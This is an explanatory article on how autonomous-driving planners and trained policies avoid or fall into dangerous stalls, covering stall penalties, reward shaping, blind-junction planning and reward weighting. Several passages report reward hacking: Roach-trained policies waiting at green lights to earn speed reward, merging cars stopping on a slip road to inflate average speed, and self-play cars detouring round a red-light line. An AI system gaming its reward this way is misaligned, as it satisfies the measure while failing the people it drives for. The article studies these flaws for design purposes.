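A dangerous stall is a stop in a place where standing still is hazardous, such as a junction, a live lane or a railway crossing. Engineers also need to consider how long the car stands there and whether its way out is clear, because some stops in these places are necessary, such as when a pedestrian walks in front of a car in the middle of a junction.

At a junction, the dangerous place to stop is the conflict area, where the car's path meets the path of other traffic. The car occupies this area until its rear bumper has left. A car 4.5 metres long that starts with its front bumper at the edge of a road 5 metres wide must therefore travel 9.5 metres to clear it. From a standstill, at an acceleration of 3 m/s², this takes 2.5 seconds.

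Waiting 90 seconds behind the line at a red light is a proper stop, and so is stopping for four seconds inside the junction for a pedestrian. The car has stalled if it still hasn't moved half a minute after the pedestrian has gone, even though the road ahead is empty. A car that follows a queue into the junction and gets stuck there is a harder case, because it cannot leave. The mistake was to enter without room on the far side.

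Stops in live lanes need a similar penalty, even where no paths cross. Jaeger and colleagues describe planners whose route software fixes the point at which the car must change lane. If another vehicle is in the way there, the car has to stop and wait for it to pass. On a motorway, this disrupts traffic and may lead to a rear-end collision, though it might be harmless on a quiet street.

### Four ways to discourage stalls

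The most direct method is a charge for each second the car stands still, with a weight that depends on the place:

*J*(stall) = Σₜ *w*(*x*ₜ) · *s*ₜ · Δ*t*

Here *x*ₜ is the car's position at step *t*, *w* is the penalty per second at that position, and Δ*t* is the length of the step. The term *s*ₜ is 1 if the car is slower than a threshold such as 0.1 m/s, and 0 otherwise. Engineers might set *w* to 0 behind a stop line, 1 in an ordinary lane and 50 on a railway crossing.

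Engineers can estimate the penalty for stopping somewhere from the danger of standing there. If a stationary car in a certain junction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit each second, and the planner's penalty for a collision is 10,000, the penalty for stopping there should be 1 per second. This assumes that the planner's collision term leaves out that danger, as it may if the software predicts that everyone else will brake. If the collision term already includes it, the new penalty counts the same risk twice. A constant penalty works poorly on a railway crossing, where the danger is close to zero until a train approaches and then becomes extreme. The penalty would be too high for most of the wait and much too low at the end.

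The penalty can keep the car off a level crossing only if the planner predicts that the car will have to stop there. Suppose a lorry ahead is rolling slowly over the rails, and the software predicts that it will keep going. The plan to follow it includes no stop on the rails, so it incurs no penalty, and the car drives on. If the lorry then halts, the penalty first applies when the car is already on the rails. From then on, it favours any trajectory that gets the car off sooner, including reversing. If the car is boxed in, every candidate trajectory incurs the same penalty, so their ranking doesn't change.

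A progress reward gives credit for distance covered along the route, so a stopped car gets none. It discourages stalls by the same amount in a junction as behind the stop line. It can even encourage the car to enter a junction it cannot clear, since the first few metres count as progress.

A minimum-speed penalty has the same flaw, and it also penalises careful slow driving, such as creeping forward at 0.5 m/s to see round a parked van.

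Engineers can instead write a rule that the car may not enter the conflict area until its exit is free. For a car 4.5 metres long that keeps a 2-metre gap to the vehicle ahead, the rule requires 6.5 metres of empty road beyond that area. It should also require enough time to cross before other traffic arrives. This is the only one of the four methods that deals with the queue problem directly, but it has no effect once the car has entered, and another driver may take the empty space while the car is crossing.

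| Method | Before the car enters | After the car has stopped inside |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per second, weighted by place | Discourages entry if the planner predicts the stop | Favours leaving, if any candidate can leave |
| Progress reward | Favours entry, even without a free exit | Favours leaving, as it would anywhere |
| Minimum-speed penalty | Favours entry, even without a free exit | Favours leaving, as it would anywhere |
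| No entry until the exit is free | Prevents entry | No effect |

This division is less strict for a policy that learns from a reward. During training, the car can follow a lorry onto a railway crossing and get stuck thousands of times. The later penalties then lower the value of entering the crossing, even if the policy never makes an explicit forecast. This requires a simulator in which lorries stop beyond railway crossings, and a reward that penalises getting stuck there.

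### A reward for waiting at red lights

Early attempts to train driving policies with simple rewards worked mainly on empty roads. In traffic, a reward for completing the route gives a policy little guidance early in training, so researchers turned to reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour thought to help. Roach, a popular planner for the CARLA simulator, learned from a shaped reward. Handwritten rules calculated the speed, position and orientation the car should have at each moment, and the reward increased as the car came closer to these targets.

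The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car standing there earned the full speed reward at every step. Jaeger and colleagues found that some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green. CARLA's lights often have long red phases and short green ones. If a light were red for 50 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moved would collect the full speed reward five-sixths of the time, without risking a collision by driving on.

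An early version of the policy, after about 2 million steps of experience, waited at a green light in this way. Many training runs later stopped doing this, but traces remained. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to catch the next red light. This is a guess, but it fits the reward.

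Their own method, CaRL, pays only for progress along the route:

*r*ₜ = *RC*ₜ × ∏*p*ₜ − *T*

*RC*ₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step *t*. Each soft penalty *p*ₜ is 1 if the car keeps a rule and lower if it does not. Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets the product to 0. Speeding reduces it gradually, to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit, and so does drifting from the lane centre towards the markings. If a forecast shows a collision within one second, the factor is 0.5, and breaking all six comfort limits also gives 0.5. If the car completes 0.1 per cent of the route in a step while under the collision warning and breaking three comfort limits, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.0375 instead of 0.1.

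Major faults end the episode, so the car loses any further reward from the rest of the route. These faults are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and failing to exceed 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. *T* is an additional penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for the other faults. It has to be small because an untrained policy crashes often, and a heavy penalty at that stage would train it not to set off.

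This closes the red-light loophole because waiting earns no points. A route contains only 100, however long the car takes. The formula doesn't explicitly reward arriving early, but the discount factor gives the car some incentive to do so.

### What happened with larger training batches

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards at two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the set of driving samples used for one update to the network. Larger mini-batches make it practical to collect experience on many simulators at once. The test used 36 routes in CARLA, each 1 to 2 kilometres long, with hazards such as other cars running red lights. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction.

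With 256 samples in each mini-batch, the Roach reward scored 34 and CaRL scored 21. With 1,024, the Roach reward fell to 2 and CaRL rose to 38. Each figure is an average over five training runs. At the larger size, the policy with the Roach reward got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car can earn a high reward for its position and orientation. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

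The researchers hypothesise that larger batches reduce the random variation that would otherwise help a policy escape a poor habit. The comparison is still good evidence that whether a shaped reward leads to stalling can depend on a training setting that seems unrelated to driving. It doesn't show that simple rewards are always better, since CaRL's scored 13 points lower at the usual batch size.

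They then trained CaRL for a week on one server with eight graphics processors, using 300 million samples, about 30 times as many as earlier work. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns of the final results table, which follow the benchmark's own way of counting.

| Planner | How it works | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions | Minimum-speed infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
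| PDM-Lite | Handwritten rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 | 7.67 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| PlanT | Copies PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 | 3.18 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 | 7.12 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 2.55 | 18.05 |

CaRL far outperformed the other planners trained by reinforcement learning. Part of its lead may come from its reward, which, unlike Roach's, closely matches the driving score. PDM-Lite did better still, but it receives information that no real car would have, including which hazard is about to occur. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

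The researchers tested CaRL only in simulation and gave it exact positions for everything around it, so the results are weak evidence of how it would drive a car that relies on cameras and lidar. They also tested it in towns where it had trained, and they trained it on seven types of hazard. CaRL often missed motorway exits. Another common failure was accelerating too slowly to get away from a car running a red light, which then hit it from behind.

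CaRL's protection against stalls is also crude. The 90-second limit is the same in a junction as in a quiet side street, and a car that rolls at 0.2 m/s never triggers it. When Jaeger and colleagues moved CaRL to the nuPlan simulator, where each scene lasts 15 seconds, they dropped the limit because they could not choose a sensible duration. They also stopped counting collisions while the car is stationary, because nuPlan's replayed traffic sometimes drives into it in ways it cannot avoid. A car that stopped in a live lane and was hit would therefore lose only progress.

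Many cars in nuPlan finish their route before the scene ends, and with no further rewards available, they had no incentive to keep avoiding collisions. The policies drove aggressively to make progress early. The researchers added a survival bonus, worth 60 of the 100 available points, for lasting the full 15 seconds, so a car that never moves can score 60, although driving still scores higher.

CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 in nuPlan's replayed traffic and 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, slightly below the rule-based PDM-Closed. A version with a reward closer to nuPlan's own weighted average beat PDM-Closed, with scores of 93.9 and 93.1. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse because policies got stuck standing still, which earns a perfect score on everything except progress. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it cannot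 avoid driving at first.

### A blind junction in Nagoya

A better reward doesn't free a car whose safety rule forbids it to enter. Narksri (2022), in *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles*, tackles this problem for narrow streets in Japan, where walls and buildings often stand right at the corner. Many planners deal with such corners by assuming that a vehicle is always approaching at high speed from just out of sight. The car may cross only if

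*t*(car) < *t*(other)

where *t*(car) is the time it needs to clear the conflict area and *t*(other) is the time until the first other vehicle could reach it. Otherwise the car must stay out. As it approaches, its speed can be at most √(2*ax*), where *x* is the distance to the junction and *a* is its braking rate of 3 m/s². This allows 7.7 m/s at a distance of 10 metres and 3.5 m/s at 2 metres, so the car can always stop before the edge.

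Suppose both roads are 5 metres wide and the sensor is 2 metres behind the front bumper. When the bumper reaches the edge of the junction, the sensor can see only 5.6 metres along the crossing road, measured from the junction's centre. A hidden vehicle at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) would arrive in less than 0.7 seconds. The car needs 2.5 seconds to clear the junction from a standstill, so it waits. It cannot see any farther without moving, so it can never rule out the imaginary vehicle and stays stopped.

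Narksri instead assumes that hidden drivers can see the car and react to it. Because the sensor sits behind the bumper, other drivers can see the car before it can detect them. With the bumper half a metre short of the junction, the sensor covers 5 metres of the crossing road, while drivers up to 15 metres away can see the car's nose. The planner represents hidden traffic by many imaginary vehicles, each with its own position and speed. Once the car's nose has been in view of an imaginary vehicle for 2.3 seconds, that vehicle stops for the car if it can do so by braking at no more than 1.5 m/s². Otherwise, it only slows down and goes first.

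These reactions come from recordings of 18 people, including driving instructors and drivers aged 65 or over, who made 232 crossings of blind junctions in Nagoya. Their speeds fell into three groups: steady, slowing, and slowing sharply.

Narksri compared the planner in simulation with a baseline that assumed hidden vehicles never slow down. Where two 5-metre-wide roads met, both cars stopped at the edge of the junction. The new planner's car waited a few seconds until the nearby imaginary vehicles had given way, then crossed. The baseline's car was still stopped when the simulation ended after 20 seconds. On 15-metre-wide roads, the two planners drove identically and neither car stopped, because the crossing road came into view early enough.

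With the sensor moved to the front bumper, the new planner's car crossed the narrow junction without stopping, slowing only to 1.8 m/s. Sensor placement therefore partly explains some stalls that look like planner faults.

The planner's weak point is its assumption that hidden drivers will notice the car and respond. A driver at 8.3 m/s covers 19 metres during the 2.3-second reaction time and another 23 metres while braking at 1.5 m/s², so a comfortable stop takes about 42 metres. Some drivers in the recordings kept up a relatively high speed through the junction. Narksri proposes that drivers switch from cruising to yielding when they see another vehicle, but the three groups of speeds don't establish that this is why they slowed. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that an earlier method may be too optimistic in expecting other vehicles to respond to the self-driving car. The planner also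 considers only hidden vehicles, not cyclists or pedestrians.

### When a stall penalty misfires

A penalty for standing still can make a dangerous movement look worthwhile. Suppose a car is halfway across a junction when a pedestrian steps in front of it. Standing there costs 50 per second and a collision costs 10,000, so waiting 3 seconds for the pedestrian to pass costs 150. If the planner adds up the costs, it will drive on whenever it estimates the chance of a collision to be below 1.5 per cent. With a penalty of 5 per second, that threshold falls to 0.15 per cent. A per-second penalty that grows with time is worse in this respect, because it makes the car accept more risk the longer the pedestrian takes.

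CaRL's discount factor can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. On a 1-kilometre training route at a steady 10 m/s, the car earns 0.1 points per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its future rewards are worth about 10 points. A one-second wait reduces that by almost 1 point, and an immediate collision reduces it by about 11. If nothing else mattered, going at once would be better than waiting one second whenever the chance of a collision was below about 9 per cent, or below 58 per cent if the wait were ten seconds. The soft penalties counteract this. A single warning of a collision within one second halves the car's rewards for the next 50 seconds, a loss of about 5 points, so squeezing through a tight gap to save one second isn't worthwhile. Doing so to save ten seconds still is, if the car avoids a collision.

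Engineers can prevent such trades by making collision risk a hard constraint and applying the stall penalty only to trajectories that satisfy it. The penalty then cannot make the car hit the pedestrian, but it also cannot get the car out of a dangerous place if the planner wrongly rules out every way forward.

A stall penalty can also punish a car for waiting lawfully. CaRL's 90-second limit makes no exception for red lights or blocked roads. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, other vehicles regularly block the road, and the car behind them receives a low progress score that better driving might not have raised. Engineers can switch the penalty off at a red light, but they should not also reward the wait, as Roach does.

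If the penalty applies only below 0.1 m/s, a car can avoid it by crawling through the junction at 0.2 m/s, which would take 47 seconds for the 9.5 metres in the earlier example. Penalising all the time spent in the conflict area removes that loophole.

A heavy penalty for stopping in a dangerous place can also make the car stall before it gets there. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the exit will close after the car enters, leaving it stuck for 20 seconds at a penalty of 50 per second. The expected penalty for entering is 50. If the penalty for waiting at the line is 1 per second, the planner would rather wait there for up to 50 seconds than accept that risk, and in steady traffic the risk may be no lower after the wait.

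One way to avoid this is to let the exit rule decide whether the car enters the junction, and to penalise standing there only while the way out is clear. The penalty then grows with every second the car stands still on an empty road, but doesn't apply while it waits for a pedestrian or a queue. However, this depends on the car judging correctly that the way out is clear. If it stops for an obstacle that isn't there, the same error also switches off the penalty.

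## How adding or reweighting a term changes the manoeuvre

A visibility term encourages the car to move forward at a blind junction, and a stall penalty discourages it from stopping with its front in the crossing lane. A planner that uses both adds them together, and their effects may cancel, so that the car drives as it would without either term.

### Two new terms at a blind junction

Suppose a car is at a stop line, and a parked van that will leave in ten seconds hides the crossing road. The planner's cost function is

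*J* = 10,000 × collision probability + discomfort + 0.5 × seconds of delay

and it compares three manoeuvres, with invented numbers:

| Manoeuvre | Collision probability | Discomfort | Delay (s) | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the line | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Creep forward, look, then cross | 0.0003 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Cross blind | 0.002 | 2 | 0 | 22 |

The car currently waits, and its engineers want it to get a better view of the hidden road before crossing. They add a reward equal to 5 times the share of that road that a manoeuvre reveals before the car commits to crossing. Creeping reveals 0.6 of the road, so its reward is 3 and its cost falls from 6 to 3. The other two manoeuvres reveal nothing in time, so their costs stay the same, and the car now creeps instead of waiting.

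Creeping includes two seconds of standing in the conflict area. If the engineers add a penalty of *w* for each second the car stops there, the cost of creeping becomes 3 + 2*w*. When *w* is above 1, this exceeds the waiting cost of 5, so the stall penalty outweighs the visibility reward and the car goes back to waiting at the line.

Testing each term alone would not expose the problem, because the car does what the engineers wanted in both tests. It creeps forward with only the visibility reward, and with only the penalty it waits at the line and never stops in the conflict area.

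Defining the penalty wrongly does more harm. If it applies to every second that the car stands still, it also applies to the ten seconds at the line. Waiting then costs 5 + 10*w* and creeping costs 3 + 2*w*, while crossing blind still costs 22 because the car never stops. Above *w* = 9.5, crossing blind has the lowest cost.

| Manoeuvre | Original cost | With visibility reward | Reward, plus 2 per second stopped in the conflict area | Reward, plus 10 per second stopped anywhere |
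|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the line | **5** | 5 | **5** | 105 |
| Creep, look, cross | 6 | **3** | 7 | 23 |
| Cross blind | 22 | 22 | 22 | **22** |

The correct charge and the reward need tuning together. If *v* is the weight on visibility, creeping beats waiting when 6 − 0.6*v* + 2*w* < 5, or

*v* > 1.67 + 3.33*w*

For each extra unit of stall charge, the visibility weight, *v*, must rise by 3.3 units to keep the car creeping. But the engineers can't raise *v* indefinitely, because a higher *v* also makes the car accept more risk. With *v* at 5 and no stall charge, the car creeps as long as its chance of a collision in doing so is below 0.05 per cent. With *v* at 50, that limit rises to 0.32 per cent.

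It may be better to give the planner another manoeuvre. Suppose the car could creep to the edge of the conflict area and look from there, with a collision probability of 0.0001, a discomfort of 1, a delay of 7 seconds and 0.4 of the hidden road revealed. This costs 5.5 without the visibility reward and 3.5 with it, and never incurs the stall charge. If the proposer generates this shorter creep, the car stops at the edge instead of in the crossing lane once *w* passes 0.25. Without this option, the stall charge sent the car back to the line.

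At any one junction, the car switches manoeuvre abruptly when a weight crosses a threshold, and that threshold differs between junctions. If the van were going to stay for 20 seconds, for example, the waiting penalty would be 10 and the car would creep even without the visibility reward. A fleet-wide average such as mean waiting time can therefore change smoothly as a weight rises, hiding the abrupt changes at individual junctions.

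### Reweighting an existing term

The engineers could also have made the car creep by changing a weight they already had. Changing one at a time from the original cost function gives these ranges:

| Weight | Original value | Values at which the car creeps |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, per second | 0.5 | 0.67 to 4.5 |
| Collision | 10,000 | 588 to 6,667 |
| Discomfort | 1 | None |
| Visibility | 0 | Above 1.67 |

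Setting the discomfort weight to zero only makes creeping and waiting score the same. The delay weight needs to rise by only a third, apparently the smallest change in the table, but the new weight applies wherever the car trades time against risk. At a weight of 0.5, the planner accepts a 1 in 20,000 chance of a collision to save one second. At 0.67, it accepts 1 in 15,000, including beside schools and cyclists. With a delay weight above 4.5, the car crosses this junction blind. A visibility term affects only scenes with hidden road, which is the main argument for adding a term instead of reweighting an old one.

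### The same weights with a different search

The table of ranges assumes that the planner calculates every cost correctly. Many planners only estimate costs by sampling possible futures, so their search settings can also change the manoeuvre. Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024) measured this effect at junctions without traffic lights in *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, where they varied the search parameters and kept the reward weights fixed.

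Their planner receives a reward at each time step with three parts:

- −100 × Δ*v* for driving Δ*v* m/s below the desired speed, or −100 × Δ*v*² if the shortfall is under 1 m/s or the car is too fast;
- −*a*² for an acceleration of *a* m/s²;
- −10,000 for a crash.

Comfort has little effect on this sum. The hardest braking available to the car, 2 m/s², adds 4 per step, while driving 1 m/s too slowly adds 100. One step at 5 m/s below the desired speed adds as much as a 5 per cent chance of a crash.

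To choose an acceleration, the planner draws a set of guesses, called particles, about where the other vehicles are and which way they will turn. It simulates several thousand short futures, called episodes, and picks the acceleration with the best average reward. Kollarčík and Hanzálek varied the number of particles, the number of episodes, the number of steps the planner looked ahead, the length of each step, and an exploration constant that controls how often the search tries actions that have looked poor so far. They ran each combination 50 times in two scenes built from aerial recordings of real traffic.

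In the first scene, the car had to give way to two vehicles at a roundabout, and it avoided crashing under most settings. Crashes became common with 100 or fewer particles (the default was 300) or 500 or fewer episodes (the default was 3,000). They were also frequent when the planner looked only one step ahead and steps were half a second or shorter, but looking two steps ahead was enough to prevent this. Above these thresholds, more computation brought little improvement. On a laptop, the default settings ran faster than real time only with one-second steps, so the planner had little computation to spare.

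In the second scene, a vehicle with priority approached a three-way junction and then turned away. It was never a danger, but the self-driving car could not know that beforehand, and slowing down to find out lowered its reward. The short horizons and small samples that had led to crashes at the roundabout earned higher rewards here because the planner failed to detect the possible collision and kept its speed. An engineer who tuned the search on this junction alone would have chosen the settings that led to crashes at the roundabout.

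Kollarčík and Hanzálek suggest that changing the reward weights might adjust how much the car slows down to look, but they did not test this. Their results on the exploration constant are still relevant to reweighting, because the constant and the rewards are on the same scale. Multiplying all the weights by ten has the same effect in their planner as dividing the exploration constant by ten, whereas it would change nothing in a planner that compares every candidate exactly. The default constant of 20,000 would then be equivalent to 2,000, well below the 10,000 at which crashes became regular.

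The other vehicles in these simulations followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. This is reasonable for a car that has to give way, but it leaves out drivers who slow down to let someone in.

### Policies trained on many weightings

As described earlier, a trained policy can follow new weights without retraining if engineers varied the weights during training and fed them in as an input. It then learns to maximise

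𝔼[Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*r*ⱼₜ]

where *r*ⱼₜ is the value of term *j* at step *t*, *c*ⱼ is its weight, and the average runs over randomly drawn weights as well as over traffic. For the blind junction, engineers could draw a stall charge between 0 and 10 for each simulated car, tell the policy the value, and choose the charge they prefer once training is over.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave each road user in a simulator called GIGAFLOW its own reward weights. Up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one network controls all of them, an arrangement known as self-play. The reward has terms for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and staying centred and aligned in the lane, with penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. Road users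 cannot observe each other's weights. Some drive cautiously, others are likely to run traffic lights, and a few will drive against traffic, so a cautious car has to learn to cope with reckless ones.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on one server with eight graphics processors. The policy beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They blamed most of the others on the benchmark's own vehicles, which sometimes swerved into the car, or on scenes that began with a collision already in progress. In simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. These results are strong, but the researchers assigned the blame themselves, and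 the same policy controlled the traffic in the longest test.

### The settings of a careful driver

Rowe and colleagues' simulator, Gigapixel, uses a reward modelled on GIGAFLOW's. For their tests, they fixed all the weights at what they call a "careful-driver" setting. The main ones are:

| Term | When it applies | Training range | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | On impact, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
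| Leaving the road | On leaving | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Red light | On each violation | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Discomfort | Each step, for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Speeding | Each step above the limit | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Progress (reward) | Each second above 2.5 m/s in the lane's direction | 0 to 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Time | Each second while moving or accelerating | 0 to 0.00005 | 0.000025 |

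Reaching the goal also earns a bonus of 1. The zero for speeding looks odd for a careful driver, but it may do no harm because the simulator also caps each vehicle's speed.

Four of these weights are already at the top of their range, so engineers who wanted still more caution about collisions could not raise the collision weight further without retraining. They might do better to lower the weight on discomfort. For example, an emergency stop that exceeds a comfort limit four times incurs a penalty of 0.2. A collision at 10 m/s incurs a penalty of 4, and the car would probably also miss the goal bonus, for a total loss of 5. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller terms, braking is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is above 4 per cent. Dividing the discomfort weight by ten lowers that threshold to 0.4 per cent.

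Rowe and colleagues describe the time penalty as a way to discourage stalling, but their published formula doesn't apply it to a stationary car. This may be an error in the printed formula that isn't in the software. As printed, a car that creeps at 1 m/s to see past a van incurs the time penalty and gets no progress reward, so it scores slightly worse on these two terms than a car that stands still. These amounts are tiny compared with the goal bonus, which is the car's main incentive to move.

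In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to provoke collisions, the scoring planner trained this way scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the same design trained on human driving. It gave way to the aggressive vehicles and often got stuck, while the other planner drove fast enough to leave them behind. But across the whole test, it collided at an average of 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the other planner. An impact at the higher speed carries about seven times the energy, so the planner with the lower score may well be safer.

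On the real scenes in NAVSIM's difficult set, the self-play version had slightly fewer at-fault collisions and made less progress. It scored 49.8 on Extended Comfort, which compares successive plans, against 73.3 for the version trained on human driving, even though its discomfort weight was at the maximum. This is probably because the training reward penalised harsh acceleration and jerk but had no term for changing plans. Rowe and colleagues tested only the careful setting, so their results don't separate the effect of the weights from that of self-play.

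### How behaviour responds as a weight rises

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) provides more direct evidence about individual weights. The researchers trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car, and recorded how often vehicles with different weights broke each rule.

The researchers drew the weight for leaving the road from between 0 and 1. Vehicles with very low weights left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. The researchers suggest that even a modest penalty is enough because a car gains little by hitting the edge of the road.

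Collisions also depend on the other driver. Pairs in which both vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. At least one vehicle had a weight that low in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with about 19 per cent of pairs under random pairing. These drivers crash because the collision penalty is small relative to the reward for progress. The penalty is *C*(1 + 0.1*v*), where *C* is the collision weight and *v* is the speed, so with *C* at 0.05 a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 0.1 from the reward, while reaching the next waypoint adds 0.25. Once one vehicle had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference, so a car's own caution gives it limited protection from a reckless driver.

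Lane position followed its setting much more closely. Each car had a preferred offset of up to 30 centimetres from the lane centre, and cars generally drove close to that offset. They fell short only at the far right, probably because they reached the edge of the road.

Reweighting did not help where the reward lacked a term or defined one badly. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so Sisask and colleagues included no penalty for running a stop sign. In CARLA, their policy often ran them. Of 117 violations they watched, 62 per cent happened when there was no other vehicle for the car to deal with, and 14 per cent created a dangerous situation. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which vehicle gave way in only one of 63 staged encounters.

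The red-light penalty applied to crossing a line that spanned only the lanes entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car drove round the end of the line through the oncoming lane. A larger weight would make this detour more attractive, since it avoids the whole penalty. The researchers propose a further penalty for driving through the junction itself on red.

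Their best policy scored 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on a different map, so this is weak evidence against varying the weights. In one recurring stall, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way, and both stopped and stayed there. In self-play, the oncoming car runs on the same network and can learn to make room, but CARLA's vehicles do not.

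### The price of an adjustable policy

A policy that has to drive well under every weighting may drive less well under the one its engineers want. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports a test of this on recorded scenes from Waymo's dataset. A policy with no adjustable weights had a goal score of 99.29 per cent. Adding GIGAFLOW-style inputs for three weights (reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road) reduced the score to 94.70 per cent. The researchers who made this comparison were proposing a rival method, which scored 99.41 per cent, and their finding conflicts with GIGAFLOW's own results. The loss may depend on how long the policy trains and how widely the weights vary.

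*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) calls the approach highly effective, but points out that engineers must still choose the distribution from which the weights are drawn, even though they no longer choose the weights themselves. If nearly all the simulated drivers are polite, the policy gets little practice with rude ones. In the same study, policies trained on fixed rewards had almost no at-fault collisions in traffic controlled by the same kind of policy, but had more among rule-based vehicles. The gap was larger with the more complex of two rewards, so adding terms does not necessarily make a policy more robust.

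When a trained policy fails in *CounterPlay* (2026), the software returns to an earlier moment in the scene and tries again with different weights, looking for a driving style that succeeds. Further training can then correct the failure. A car that waits indefinitely behind a van under cautious weights might get past under more assertive ones, which would show engineers that the policy was already able to pass it.

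### Changes of style in commercial software

Companies rarely publish this much about their own systems. Outsiders typically have to rely on sources like the forum thread *FSD beta V10.11*, in which a Tesla owner posted release notes for an early version of the company's driver-assistance software. One item in the notes is an "improved creeping profile with higher jerk when creeping starts".

A car that starts to creep with a jerk of 1 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to cover the first half metre, and at 3 m/s³ it takes 1 second. Tesla's engineers could have produced the firmer start by lowering a weight on jerk, raising a limit, or replacing a speed curve written for creeping. The word "profile" in the notes may refer to such a curve, but the notes contain no weights or formulas. A lower jerk weight could make the ride less smooth everywhere, while a new creeping curve would affect only the approach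 to a blind junction.

Other items in the same notes describe changes in driving that came from better perception and prediction. Tesla attributes fewer unnecessary slowdowns to more accurate forecasts of where other vehicles will turn or merge, and to a 44.9 per cent improvement in the precision of its pedestrian and cyclist detection. The software had previously mistaken tar seams, skid marks and raindrops for people. A passenger might notice that the updated car hesitates less, but these changes do not require altering the cost function.

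At the blind junction, it is hard to tell from outside whether the planner's estimates or its cost function has changed. If better sensors lower the estimated collision risk of creeping from 0.0003 to 0.0001, the cost of creeping falls from 6 to 4 under the original weights, and the car creeps. Someone on the pavement would see the same manoeuvre if engineers had added the visibility reward instead. To find out which had changed, they would need the planner's estimates and costs from before and after the update.

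## Checking that the objective says what engineers mean

Even when engineers can read every weight in a cost function, they still have to check whether the total cost ranks ways of driving as they would. They usually run the planner, or train a policy, and see how it drives. Good driving is some evidence that the objective is right, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why good test driving is weak evidence

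A car may drive well only because its software hasn't yet learned to exploit a flaw in its reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained simulated cars to join a motorway from a slip road. They wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, where it could not slow anyone down. For example, if 20 cars on the motorway drive at 25 m/s while the merging car stands still, the average speed is 23.8 m/s. If the car merges and everyone slows to 22 m/s, the average is 22 m/s, so stopping earns the higher reward.

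Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks, including epidemic policy and insulin dosing. In five cases, policies with more capacity to exploit the reward did worse at the real goal, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly. The flawed reward and the real goal were strongly correlated in most cases, so an engineer checking a weaker policy would have seen both rise together. A company that moves to a larger network therefore needs to recheck its old reward.

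Tests can also miss rare flaws. If a flaw appears at one junction in 10,000, a test of 5,000 junctions has a 61 per cent chance of missing it. Because a planner switches manoeuvre abruptly when a weight crosses a threshold, engineers may get no warning from near misses.

The test score can have the same flaw as the objective. Under CARLA's driving score, a car that never leaves its parking space gets zero, while a car that crashes halfway gets more because it has completed part of the route. Jaeger and colleagues sensibly designed CaRL's reward so that the best possible drive under it, a complete route without infractions, is also the best under this score. But under CaRL's reward, crashing halfway also earns more than staying parked, with 50 − 1 = 49 points against 0 if rewards aren't discounted, so a high driving score can't reveal this flaw in the reward.

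### Eight checks and a survey

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight checks for reward functions, most of which engineers can make on paper before training anything. The checks apply equally to cost functions.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of driving instead of its results, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
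| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better than another, but the worse one scores higher |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying parked at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | The car can raise its score by driving badly |
| Missing outcomes | No term covers something that people care about |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same thing |
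| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjusted the reward until one particular policy drove well |
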